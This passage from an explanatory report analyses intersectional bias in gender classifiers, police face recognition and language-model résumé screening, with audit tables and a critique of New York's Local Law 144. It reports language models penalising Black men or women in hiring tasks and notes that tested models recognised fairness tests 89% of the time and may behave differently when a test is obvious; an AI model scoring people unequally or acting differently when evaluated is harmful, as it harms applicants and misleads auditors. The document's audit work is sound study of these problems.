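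The changes made little difference. A simple brightness shift moved the product's score by no more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 87% of the darker-skinned women. It corrected the labels of 5 of 212 women. A more realistic method of lightening, which adjusted the whole range of brightness to match another person's skin, corrected 9. Darkening the skin in images of 296 lighter-skinned women produced at most 2 new errors. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has minimal effect.

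"Minimal" may be slightly too strong. Only about 35 of the 212 women were mislabeled to begin with, so lightening their skin corrected between one in seven and one in four of the errors. The experiment also altered finished photographs, and brightening a photograph does not restore any detail the camera lost by underexposing a dark face. Still, most of the errors remained when the skin was lighter, so something else about these faces must have caused them.

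The team next considered hair. These are the shares of women that IBM's product labeled correctly:

| | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

Short hair lowered accuracy for both groups, and 72% of the darker-skinned women had it, compared with 46% of the lighter-skinned women. But if the darker-skinned women had worn short hair only as often as the lighter-skinned women, accuracy for them would have risen by about four points, closing less than a third of the gap. The researchers also trained classifiers on faces with the hair cropped out, and these still did much worse on darker-skinned women. One classified 66% of them correctly, compared with 81% of the lighter-skinned women. The researchers concluded that hair length was not the cause. The result does show that a gap can exist when hair is not visible, but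 those were different classifiers, and hair length probably accounted for part of the gap in IBM's own product.

Finally, they built a classifier they could inspect and searched for the smallest part of each picture that was enough to produce its label. For women, this was mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible makeup, and for men, the nose and forehead. The classifier had learned from photographs of celebrities, who tend to wear more makeup than other people. The shape of lips and cheekbones also differs on average between women of African and European descent, so software that learned mainly from European faces could easily fail on African ones.

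Later studies point to similar features. Krishnan cites research in which age, hair length and facial hair affected the errors. He also cites his own earlier study, which attributed the high error rate for Black women to a resemblance in face shape between Black women and Black men. These findings are consistent with *Gender Shades*, in which Buolamwini and Gebru had suggested face shape and styles of dress and grooming as possible causes. They do affect the remedy, because correcting the brightness of photographs would fix few of the errors, while training on a wider range of people could fix many. Muthukumar and colleagues wanted that range to include profession, culture and economic status as well as ethnicity.

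### How well the study holds up

The benchmark included 271 darker-skinned women, enough to support its main finding. Sampling error is about 5 percentage points either way for Microsoft's 20.8% error rate and 6 points for the other two products, which is small compared with the gaps between groups. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), Buolamwini told Congress that error rates reached 47% for women with the darkest skin, barely better than chance. That figure is less certain because it comes from only part of the darker-skinned group.

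A more serious limitation is that Gender Shades used only official portraits of members of parliament, which show adults in formal clothes looking into the camera. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs, where lighting and pose vary more. They also chose countries at opposite ends of the skin color range, so the results provide little information about the many people in between, including most people in Asia and Latin America.

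The Fitzpatrick scale is coarse, with three of its six types potentially applying to people seen as white and three left for everyone else. Judging skin type from a photograph adds error because lighting changes how dark a person looks. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) discusses these weaknesses and an alternative, the ten-point Monk scale. Because *Gender Shades* combined the six types into two groups, a finer scale would probably not have changed its main result, but it could have shown whether errors rise steadily with darker skin or jump at some point.

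The binary gender labels are harder to defend. The products offered only "male" and "female", so the audit had to use the same two categories, and the researchers assigned them without asking the politicians. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that this leaves out transgender people's identities. The open letter to Amazon raised the same problem, as VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis* reports. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites a test by Scheuerman and colleagues, who ran services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on photographs that people had tagged with their own gender. The services were right about 98% of the people tagged as women, did worse on transgender people, and could not label non-binary people correctly because they had no category for them. Software that mislabels every non-binary person could still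 get a perfect score in an audit like *Gender Shades*.

### Gender classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests mostly involve free software that researchers use, rather than the commercial products of 2017. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, ran three popular programs, InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace, on 26,400 artificial faces. They made the faces with two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, asking for photos of Asian, Black or white men and women with traits such as "happy" or "untrustworthy". The programs were nearly perfect on most groups of men, much worse on women, and worst on Black women. The programs also made more mistakes on women's faces when the request included a negative trait.

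The order is the same as in 2017, but the error rates are not comparable because Doh and colleagues counted a label as correct if it matched the gender in the request. If Stable Diffusion drew a masculine-looking face when asked for an "unattractive" woman, and the classifier labelled it male, that counted as a classifier error.

Researchers still rely on these programs. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (September 2026) used DeepFace to count men and women in 8,100 generated pictures of people in various occupations, and DeepFace labeled 76% of them men. One of the researchers checked 50 pictures by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48. The study argues that no plausible amount of error could explain such a large imbalance, which is convincing for the overall figure. But if about a quarter of the pictures showed women, a random 50 would include only about 12 women, perhaps three or four of them with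 darker skin. A check that small could not detect an error rate like the ones Buolamwini and Gebru found.

Better training methods may reduce the gap. Krishnan trained classifiers on pictures with written captions, so that they would learn more about a face than its label, and reported higher accuracy and smaller differences between groups defined by gender and race. Training does not require data on anyone's race, but researchers still need data on race or skin type to check whether the method has worked.

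## Does face recognition used by police show the same pattern?

Face recognition used by police shows the same pattern only partly. In a 2025 test of the software that all UK police forces use to search their national database of custody photographs, searches for Black women produced false matches more often than searches for any other group. *Gender Shades* had similarly found that gender classifiers performed worst on darker-skinned women. But at the strictest setting, the police software missed Black men most often, and most people known to have been wrongfully arrested after a face-recognition search were Black men.

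### How face recognition works and goes wrong

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, scores how similar two lists are, and reports a match if the score is above a set level, called the match threshold.

One-to-one matching compares two photographs to check whether they show the same person, as when a phone checks its owner's face before unlocking. One-to-many matching compares one photograph with a database of them. Police use it to identify people in security camera images.

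Face recognition can make two kinds of error. A false positive links photographs of two different people, and a false negative fails to link two photographs of the same person. Raising the similarity score required for a match produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. If a phone fails to recognize its owner, she can try again, but a false positive in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect.

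Every face in a database is another chance of a false match. The usual measure for one-to-many matching is the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for a person who is not in the database that nevertheless return a match above the threshold. When the rate is low, it is roughly

false positive identification rate ≈ number of faces in the database × chance that two different faces match

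To keep the rate at 1% with a million faces in the database, the software can wrongly match only one pair of faces in 100 million. Some algorithms search in other ways and do not follow this formula.

### NIST's tests in 2019

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), of the US standards institute NIST, were the first to measure how the errors of one-to-many algorithms differ between demographic groups. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, they ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs from US government files, including mugshots and visa applications.

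The groups differed much more in false positives than in false negatives, where rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. In one-to-one matching, women had two to five times as many false positives as men. The gaps between people born in different parts of the world were larger, often a factor of 10 and sometimes more than 100. False positive rates were highest for people from East and West Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the gaps depend partly on whose faces developers use for training.

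To test one-to-many matching, the team built several databases of mugshots of people aged 20 to 40, including one of half a million Black men and half a million Black women. At the same threshold, many algorithms had a false positive identification rate about ten times as high for Black women as for Black men.

The industry replied that the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups, and NIST's results partly support this. Grother and colleagues detected no difference in false positives for some one-to-many algorithms, including those of the French company Idemia, so a large gap is not inevitable. But a police force normally uses a single algorithm, so it needs to know how that one performs. The more accurate algorithm is also not always the fairer one. NIST illustrated its results with charts of two algorithms, one with a large gap for Black women and one from Idemia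 with almost none. Judging by the charts, Idemia's more often failed to find people who were in the database.

### NIST's results in 2025 and 2026

NIST continues to test one-to-one algorithms and summarizes the results in a public table. A March 2025 version of NIST's *FRTE Demographics* divides people by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, which makes 50 combined groups. For each algorithm, the table gives the highest false positive rate in any of the 50, so a high rate in one group is visible even when the average is low.

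The table's other comparisons take one attribute at a time. They give the ratio of false positive rates for women and men, for East Africans and Eastern Europeans, and for people over 65 and young adults, each averaged over the other two attributes. Suppose women's false positive rate is ten times men's in one region and the same as men's in the other four. NIST uses the geometric mean, so the published ratio would be the fifth root of 10 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1, or about 1.6. A buyer would see a mild gender gap, although the gap is severe in one region and absent in the others. For false negatives, the table compares only regions of birth.

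The gaps remained in the September 2026 results, which Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*.

### The software behind the UK Police National Database

The clearest figures on combined groups are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the report. The laboratory, which is the UK's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database.

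The study recruited 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, including 60 Black women and 51 Black men. Its search images were photographs of these volunteers, including selfies and outdoor snapshots. The reference database held about 180,000 real custody images from the Metropolitan Police, 30,000 for each of six groups defined by gender and ethnicity. In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a custody-style photograph of the volunteer, and the software ranked that photograph first in all but three.

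In another 3,914 searches, the laboratory left the volunteer out of the database, so any match was false. The table gives the false positive identification rate at five thresholds, from strictest to loosest.

| | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
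| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| All women | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.8% | 18.7% | 41.7% |
| All Black people | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| Everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the single-axis averages were 5.5% for Black people and 3.8% for women. The average for Black people is far from the rates for both Black women (9.9%) and Black men (0.4%). White men's rate was 0.0%, and adding the differences for white women (0.1 points) and Black men (0.4 points) gives an expected rate of only 0.5% for Black women. Almost all of their actual rate is therefore due to the interaction between race and gender. At a threshold of 0.7, white men's rate is not zero, so the two effects can also be multiplied. Adding them gives an expected rate of 33%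 for Black women and multiplying them gives 48%, both far below the actual 72%.

The gender gap in this test also came entirely from Black women. For Asian and white volunteers combined, the group figures imply a rate at 0.8 of about 1.2% for women and 1.8% for men. The laboratory found no significant difference between Asian women and Asian men (p = 0.339, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time), or between white women and white men. The software was therefore "biased against women" on average, but not against most of the women in the test.

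The 9.9% rate for Black women is based on only 60 women, so it is uncertain by about five points either way. The difference from Black men is still too large to plausibly be due to chance (p < 0.001). But the comparison with white women is fragile. Black women's rate was about 100 times theirs, but white women's 0.1% probably represents one false match in about 800 searches, and a second would have halved the ratio.

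The ratio also depends heavily on the threshold. Black women's rate is 12 times white women's at 0.75 and about five times at 0.7. But the gap between the rates grows as the threshold falls, from 10 percentage points at 0.8 to 57 at 0.7. Lowering the threshold makes the software look fairer by the ratio, even though it returns many more false matches, especially for Black women.

At 0.8, the rate was also much higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%). The laboratory did not publish results by age, gender and ethnicity combined, so it is unclear whether young Black women had an even higher rate than Black women as a whole. The test included 60 Black women spread over four age bands, so it could hardly have measured young Black women's rate separately.

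### Black men and missed matches

At the strictest threshold, 0.9, the software produced no false positives, but it began to miss people who were in the database. It found the right person in 83.0% of searches for Black men, the lowest figure of any group. The others were 90.1% for Black women, 90.5% for white men, 92.1% for white women, 96.9% for Asian women and 99.0% for Asian men.

The difference between Black men and Black women fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), but the lower figure for Black people as a whole was significant. The problem was gone at 0.8, where the software found the right person in at least 98.6% of searches for every group.

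It is also not a general property of face recognition. Most of the algorithms NIST tested in 2019 missed fewer matches for Black men than for white men, although those searches compared one mugshot with another. A miss may leave a crime unsolved or a missing person unidentified, but it does not put an innocent person under suspicion, as a false positive can.

### The threshold dispute

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. An earlier laboratory review had found that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for matches, but reversed the decision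 a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads.

According to the council's documents, the higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The documents acknowledge that the higher threshold significantly reduced bias by race, age and gender, but also describe significant damage to "operational effectiveness".

The two percentages count right and wrong matches together, so they do not show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 would have removed over nine-tenths of the false positives and lowered the rate of correct matches by less than one percentage point. If police searches worked the same way, most of the lost "leads" would have been innocent people. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and a blurred picture from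 a security camera gives a lower similarity score even when the match is right, so the forces may have lost more correct matches than the test suggests. The police could have settled the question by checking how many of a sample of the lost matches were correct.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. But the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025) puts the chance of finding a person who is in the database at over 99% "at the operational setting used by police". In the laboratory's test, the software found 97.4% of such people at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8. If the ministry's figure comes from that test, the police were using a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone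 else.

The true figure may well be higher, because the Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, roughly a hundred times as many as the test database, and each extra image adds another chance of a false match. Police search it about 25,000 times a month.

The Home Office described the problem much more mildly. It wrote that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly include some demographic groups, which it did not name. It also stressed that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check every match and look for other evidence. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, was in regular contact with the ministry and the police but heard nothing about the bias until the week before publication. It called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

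### The replacement and the inspection

The Home Office had meanwhile bought a new algorithm from Idemia, one of the companies that had done well on false positives in 2019. The National Physical Laboratory also tested this algorithm. The Home Office's summary of the results, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025), states that police can use the algorithm at settings that combine high accuracy with "no significant demographic variation in performance".

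That is encouraging, but the summary gives no error rates for Black women or any other group, and "no significant variation" does not mean there was no difference. The laboratory also found no significant differences in Cognitec's false positives at 0.85, where the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for Black men, white women and white men. With about 60 people in a group, a test can miss a gap that would affect many people over hundreds of thousands of searches. The result also depends on the threshold setting. Cognitec's software also had a threshold with no false positives, but police did not want to use one that lost them matches.

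The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how officers use these searches, and the inspectorate published its report on November 11, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on one without enough further checks. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Some users also searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people.

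These findings weaken the argument that human checks make the software's bias harmless. Even careful checking is difficult, because the software selects the people in the database who look most like the person in the photograph. Grother and colleagues cite research in which people were often poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, and their performance varied with the race and sex of both the reviewer and the person pictured. Neither the laboratory nor NIST tested the software and its human reviewers together.

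A week before the inspectors reported, the government promised legislation and an independent watchdog for police use of the technology, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The new algorithm was due to come into use during 2026. The inspectors' findings suggest that the bias was still a practical problem late in the year.

### Wrongful arrests

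Most of the known wrongful arrests linked to face recognition were in the United States, and most of the people arrested were Black men. One was Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in 2020 for a theft he had not committed. An exception is Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman who was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in 2023. Her arrest followed a face-recognition search and a witness's identification from photographs.

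This is compatible with the tests, in which Black women had far more false positives than Black men, because an error rate applies to each search and police search for men much more often. The known cases are also a poor sample, since most became public because someone sued or spoke to a journalist. No wrongful arrest had come to light from searches of the UK database by November 2025, according to the police documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, although nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match.

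Police conduct matters as much as the software in these cases. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes officers who treated a search result as enough for an arrest, when it should have been the start of an investigation.

### Error rates and exposure

The number of false matches in a group depends on the software's error rate for that group and on how often police search for people like its members. The National Physical Laboratory tested the effect of changing the mix of people searched for. At a threshold of 0.7, with equal numbers of searches for all six groups, Black women made up 37% of the people the software wrongly ranked first and Black men 12%. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match arrests in England and Wales, Black women's share fell to 9% and Black men's rose to 16%. It concluded that who is searched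 for can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias.

The answer depends on the threshold. The next table applies the laboratory's error rates to 10,000 hypothetical searches for people who are not in the database, divided among the groups in proportion to the arrest figures the laboratory used.

| | Searches | Searches with a false match, threshold 0.7 | Searches with a false match, threshold 0.8 |
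|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 101 | 72 | 10 |
| Black men | 858 | 230 | 3 |
| Asian women | 68 | 32 | 2 |
| Asian men | 724 | 279 | 38 |
| White women | 1,331 | 198 | 1 |
| White men | 6,919 | 581 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.7, searches for Black men produce three times as many false matches as searches for Black women, because there are more than eight times as many searches for Black men. At 0.8, searches for Black women produce more false matches despite their small number, because the difference in error rates is so large. Asian men have by far the most false matches at that threshold, although they have neither the highest error rate nor the most searches. The small numbers in the last column are uncertain, but they show why neither error rates nor arrest figures alone can identify the group that suffers most.

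The risk of a false match also depends on whose photographs the police keep. In a search after a crime, the risk falls on someone in the database who looks like the person in the picture and is usually of the same gender and ethnicity. A woman whose photograph is not in the database cannot come up in such a search. The inspectors found that police had kept custody images they should have deleted, which needlessly exposed the people in them to false matches.

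Live face recognition puts other people at risk. Cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, so anyone who walks past can be falsely matched. In March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST, Parliament's research office. Essex Police paused its use after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

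Officers can also use a phone to scan people they choose. In South Wales, people from ethnic minorities were 24% of those scanned this way in 2025, compared with 11% of people arrested and about 7% of the population. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), another summary of a Guardian report, and cover only 271 people. They give ethnicity but not gender, so they do not show whether the minority people scanned were mostly men.

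More accurate software would not change whom officers choose to scan. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, opposes police use of face recognition whether or not it is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). Supporters answer that it helps the police catch dangerous criminals. Error rates are relevant to that dispute, but even equal rates for all six groups would not settle how often police should search for people in each group.

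## What do language models and hiring software do to combined groups?

In two large tests of AI systems that screen job applicants, Black men fared worst. In other tests, Black women fared worst, or women of every race fared worse than men. The newest models often show no gap by race or by gender, but most of the studies that find this don't report results for combined groups, so their averages could hide a penalty for one of those groups.

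### How a résumé audit works

Researchers compare what happens to copies of a résumé that differ only in the name, so any consistent difference in outcome must come from the name. Economists first used this method on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Employers called back 50% more of the applicants with typically white names than of those with typically Black names.

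Researchers compare combined groups by giving résumés names that signal both race and gender, such as Latisha, Demetrius, Kristine and John. They can use a Black woman's name as often as a white man's, so they avoid the small group sizes that hamper surveys of computing students.

### Two tests in which Black men came last

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested embedding models, which turn a document into a list of numbers. Software can rank résumés by how similar their numbers are to those of a job advertisement. They used 554 résumés and 571 advertisements from nine occupations, with 20 first names for each of four groups and the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. For each advertisement, they selected the most similar 10% of résumés and checked whether the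 groups were equally represented. They tested each comparison between groups 27 times, once per occupation for each of three models.

| Comparison | First group selected more | Second group selected more | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people and Black people | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men and women | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and white women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
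| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Black men lost to white men in every test and to Black women in two-thirds of them. When the races were combined, men won far more tests than women, but women won more often than men when white and Black applicants were compared separately. These results can all be true because each comparison selected the top tenth of a different pool of résumés, which moved the cutoff, and because the percentages count wins without measuring their size. An employer who saw only the combined gender result would have worried about bias against women and missed the bias against Black men.

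The gap between Black and white names is less certain than it looks. Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to match the population. When they used equally common names instead, the models favored Black applicants in 51.9% of the tests and white applicants in 22.2%. They did not repeat the four-group comparisons with these names, so we don't know whether the models would still have favored white men over Black men. But name frequency can't explain the gap between Black women and Black men, because their names were about equally common from the start. The three models were all built on Mistral-7B and may share its quirks.

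The second test used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a language model of the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, with randomly drawn education, experience and skills, and asked the model to score each from 0 to 100. The table shows each group's average difference in score from white men, after adjusting for the contents of the résumés.

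| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 (baseline) | −0.303 |
| Women | +0.223 | +0.379 |

Women as a whole scored 0.452 points higher than men, and Black applicants scored 0.074 points lower than white applicants. An audit by race alone would have found almost no gap, because it would have averaged two opposite ones. Black men scored 0.303 points below white men, but Black women scored 0.156 points above white women.

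If the gender and race gaps simply added together, Black women would score 0.080 points below white men (0.223 − 0.303 = −0.080). They actually had the highest scores of the four groups, 0.459 points above that expectation. This difference, the interaction, is larger than any of the gaps in the table.

These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they can matter near a cutoff. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average penalty of 0.3 points means that, on balance, about 6% of Black men's résumés lost five points. If an employer had accepted everyone who scored at least 80, which was about 35% of the résumés, Black men would have been 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than white men, while white women would have been 1.4 points more likely and Black women 1.7 points more likely.

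An and colleagues published an extended version in PNAS Nexus in 2025, adding GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. In their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), they report that all five models gave women higher scores and that most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

### Tests in which other groups came last

Black men do not come last in every task. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about a named person, for example in negotiations over a car. Using 42 question templates, they found that names common among Black women got the worst outcomes. Bloomberg reporters, whose work Wilson and Caliskan describe, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rank applicants for software engineering jobs, and Black women ranked first in only 11% of the tests.

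*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, were asked what each person should earn. The models estimated higher salaries for men than for women in every racial group, and the overall gap ranged from 1.0% to 2.8%. Differences by race were less consistent.

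Part of that gap came from stereotypical descriptions the researchers had also added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a smaller experiment on 300 résumés, they gave men and women the same descriptions and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Three of the four models still gave men more when told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when told to act as a senior expert with fairness training.

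Race and gender don't always interact. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers of a stated race and gender and rated their interest in job advertisements from 1 to 10. When the advertisements used subtly exclusionary language, Black women and Black men gave almost the same ratings, 6.80 and 6.78, the lowest of any race. The study found no evidence of an interaction, though with 120 ratings per group it could have missed a small one. It measured how the models portray applicants, which may differ from how the models would judge applicants.

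Even a single model can give conflicting results. GPT-3.5 gave women higher scores than men in a study by An and colleagues, but gave men higher salaries in one by Keita and colleagues. When Gao and colleagues used it to make yes-or-no decisions about whether to interview applicants, it selected men 1.9 percentage points more often than women. Different versions of GPT-3.5 may explain some of this, but the task probably matters too. An employer can't assume that software that scores applicants fairly will also set their pay fairly, or that it will treat the same group worst in both tasks.

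### Small gaps in newer models

Gao and colleagues ran the same yes-or-no test on 14 models, using 24,024 pairs of Black and white applicants for each. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favored white applicants by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. They tested 12 of the later models for gender, and ten favored women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

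Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed the models past neutrality and then brought them back. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the study included only one model from before 2024 and did not test the effects of training.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five more powerful models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. In 40,726 requests, the models rated applicants for jobs, loans and urgent medical care, made yes-or-no decisions about them, or ranked them four at a time. None of the 36 comparisons by race or gender was significant after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall, and the gap between Black and white applicants was 0.2 percentage points.

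Both studies used names that signal race and gender, so the researchers could have calculated separate results for Black men and Black women, but they reported only race gaps and gender gaps. An and colleagues found a gap between Black and white applicants that was barely distinguishable from zero, but a penalty for Black men that was four times as large. Black men could face a similar penalty in the newest models without this showing up in the published averages. Separate results for all four race and gender groups would show whether they do, though it may be unlikely given how small all the gaps are.

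### Problems with names and prompts

Besides race, gender and class, a name can suggest age or religion. Wilson and Caliskan's list of names for white men includes Huey, which may sound older than Spencer or Daniel, and their list for Black men includes Abdul. This is a particular problem for combined groups because each has its own list of names. If a model reacts badly to a few names on the list for Black men, the result looks like an interaction between race and gender. Longer lists reduce this risk, and Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names for each group.

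Being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 places in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, about as much as the largest effect of race or gender. Comparing applications of unequal quality can also create a false gap between groups. In one part of the study, Black names happened to appear more often on the weaker applications, which produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 rating points. That penalty shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared identical applications.

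Models may also behave differently when a test is obvious. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented one application under four names, the models always ranked the four equally, and when asked what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The ties don't prove a hidden preference, because the models also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on mixes of stronger and weaker applications, which the models rarely described as a fairness test.

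Most audits also use short, artificial instructions. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. The models then favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, a far larger gap than in the tests by Gao and colleagues. Finding out how a company's software treats applicants therefore requires testing it the way the company uses it.

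### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires such tests. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the audit must give results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Employers must publish a summary. Few rules require figures on combined groups, so the law is an unusual chance to see whether a legal duty can produce them.

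The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Suppose software had made the hiring decisions at the invented company in the first section.

| | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 29.1% | 1.00 |
| Women | 25.4% | 25.4 ÷ 29.1 = 0.87 |
| White applicants | 29.3% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 22.0% | 22.0 ÷ 29.3 = 0.75 |
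| White men | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 28% | 28 ÷ 30 = 0.93 |
| Black men | 26% | 26 ÷ 30 = 0.87 |
| Black women | 10% | 10 ÷ 30 = 0.33 |

Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a possible problem. Here women as a group meet the threshold, but Black applicants as a group do not. The combined figures show that Black men meet it comfortably and that the low ratio for Black applicants comes entirely from Black women.

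Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio, so it would allow an employer that published the 0.33 to keep using the software. Other laws against discrimination would still apply.

Auditors are allowed to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which can exclude the very groups that combined figures are meant to reveal. Black women earned 1.3% of the computer science degrees in the Taulbee Survey. If a software company's applicants had the same makeup, its auditor could leave out Black women.

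The 2% limit is also a poor guide to whether a group's selection rate is reliable. An auditor could omit a group of 1,900 people from a pool of 100,000, even though that is easily enough people to calculate a stable rate. But the auditor would have to include a group of five in a pool of 200, where selecting one more of them would raise the group's rate by 20 percentage points. A minimum number of people would make more sense than a minimum percentage.

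### What the published audits show

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for these documents for *Auditing the Audits*, because the city keeps no public collection of them. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. Some employers had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

Gerchick and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Wright and colleagues collected 13 audit reports containing 386 impact ratios. Of these ratios, 96% were above 0.8, which looks good on paper, but a fifth had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups.

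Missing demographic data can hide larger disparities. Suppose software selects 100 of 200 men, 90 of 200 women and 10 of 100 people who did not state their sex. The published impact ratio for women would be 0.90. If the 100 others were all women, the true rate for women would be 100 of 300, and the ratio would be 0.67. Auditors must report how many people are in the unknown category but may not use software to guess their demographics. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fall below the four-fifths threshold once the missing data was taken into account.

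The required calculations may also not match how employers use the software. For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If a company interviews only the top tenth of applicants, some groups could reach that cutoff far less often than others, even when equal shares of each group score above the median.

Auditors can also pool data from several employers and different kinds of jobs, which can hide a low ratio at one company. Research on software in use suggests that this matters. Stanford University (2026) reports on a study of assessments by Pymetrics, which has applicants play games meant to measure traits such as focus and generosity, then recommends some of them to employers. The researchers applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately. According to Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection*,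 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the software failed the rule for their group. Because the study used real people rather than identical résumés, the gaps could partly reflect differences in how they played the games. The figures are for race alone and don't show whether Black men or Black women did worse.

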